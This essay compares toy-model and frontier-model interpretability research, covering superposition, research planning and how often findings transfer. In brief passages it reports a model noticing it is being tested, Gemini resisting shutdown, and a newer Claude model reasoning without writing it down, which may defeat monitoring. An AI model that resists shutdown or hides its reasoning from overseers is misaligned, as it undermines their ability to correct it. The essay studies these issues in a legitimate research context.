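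The post offers some evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The OpenAI team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. It checked these explanations by replacing everything else in the network with average values. However, the team trained new networks designed to be easier to interpret, so its success doesn't show that an existing model has equally simple mechanisms. According to the post, the method can't scale to frontier models by itself, but researchers could learn from an interpretable version of GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

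Starting with toy models assumes that some mechanisms persist when a model's size and design change, that researchers can work out the corrections needed from one stage to the next, and that they have enough time to do so.

Diaz-Rodriguez also argues that reviewers who expect large models and exhaustive comparisons favour groups with large budgets, and may reject a clear idea tested on a small network. But a small group can prompt a finished frontier model, or examine the weights of an open one, for far less than it costs to train one. Diaz-Rodriguez's argument is strongest for questions about what training causes, because answering them requires researchers to train networks repeatedly, changing one thing at a time.

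### Is planning for impact bad for discovery?

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. A ten-year limit would make such discoveries even less likely.

The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be. The post advises the marginal researcher, someone deciding what to work on given what everyone else already does. The team thinks curiosity already attracts more people to basic science than the value of that work justifies, so one more person would do more good on practical problems. This advice is sensible if the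 team is right about the field, but the team admits that the number of people attempting full reverse-engineering is hard to judge. Somebody could check by classifying a few years of papers.

Curiosity can also lead researchers to start with frontier models. Lindsey's team often starts with a question about a frontier model and tries many things before it has a definite task. The work on Sonnet began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in deployment. Several steering vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning tests without making it misbehave more. A team whose proxy task was to stop those mentions might have declared success too early, so this example also shows why it helps to explore before settling on a task. Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers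 lack. It recommends that others stop after about two weeks to check whether their exploration is productive.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from a long-term plan to understand networks fully towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey reported in December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize. Part of Lindsey's reasoning is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigation and that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These are good reasons for a company with such models to study them, but they don't show that toy models have failed.

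### Has superposition survived?

Google DeepMind concedes that basic science would look more attractive if AGI turned out to be very different from language models. In that case, it suggests studying topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in a toy network.

That example is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after he made ordinary changes to the architecture, keeping the network's size and training data the same. From a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main role when their positive and negative values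 are treated separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also finds that the neurons it examined are predictable and easy to describe.

Cammarata calls his account a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right about InceptionV1, its polysemantic neurons matched the toy model's predictions for a different reason. Even if each neuron in a language model does only one job, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. The layers pass information through a shared list of hidden values, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. If most of those neurons do separate jobs, they can't all write to the list in perpendicular directions. The toy model may therefore still be right about the values that pass between layers, even if it is wrong about neurons.

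### What the two sides could measure

The two sides disagree partly about how much time is left, which nobody can measure directly, though researchers can measure how long earlier toy results took to become useful. Allen-Zhu published his work on Canon layers in 2025 and the large-scale tests in 2026, a gap short enough for either side. Explanations of how networks learn may take much longer to become useful than design improvements, so it would make sense to measure the two separately.

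Researchers also can't measure how similar future systems will be to current ones, but they can retest old findings on each new generation of models. Findings from frontier models can go out of date too. Google DeepMind investigated shutdown resistance mainly by reading Gemini's written reasoning and then changing its prompt. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which could make this method less reliable.

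Cost is the easiest factor to measure, and Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks were far cheaper than his large runs. The savings from toy models depend on how often their results transfer. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed designs would improve a large model, and a toy test costs a hundredth as much as a large one. If 80% of the good designs and 10% of the others pass the toy test, researchers have 13 or 14 designs left to test at full size, and 4 of them work. For the same money, they could have tested 14 or 15 randomly chosen designs at full size and found, on average, fewer than one that works. But if good and bad designs pass the toy test equally often, the test saves nothing. Toy tests also can't help with behaviour that small networks don't have, such as recognizing a safety test.

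The most useful thing to measure is therefore how often findings from toy models transfer to large ones. Some clearly have. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, the family of networks that includes Mamba. He recommends both deeper theory and more work on problems that people care about, instead of only on toy problems chosen to show off a method. But a list of successes doesn't give a success rate, because researchers have less reason to publish toy results that failed to transfer. To estimate the rate, they would have to write down their predictions before each large experiment and report every outcome. Allen-Zhu's comparison on ordinary text comes close to this. Three of its predictions largely held and the experiment couldn't test the fourth, but four predictions from one research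 programme are too few to estimate a general rate. Researchers could keep the same kind of record for frontier models by predicting which findings will hold in the next generation.
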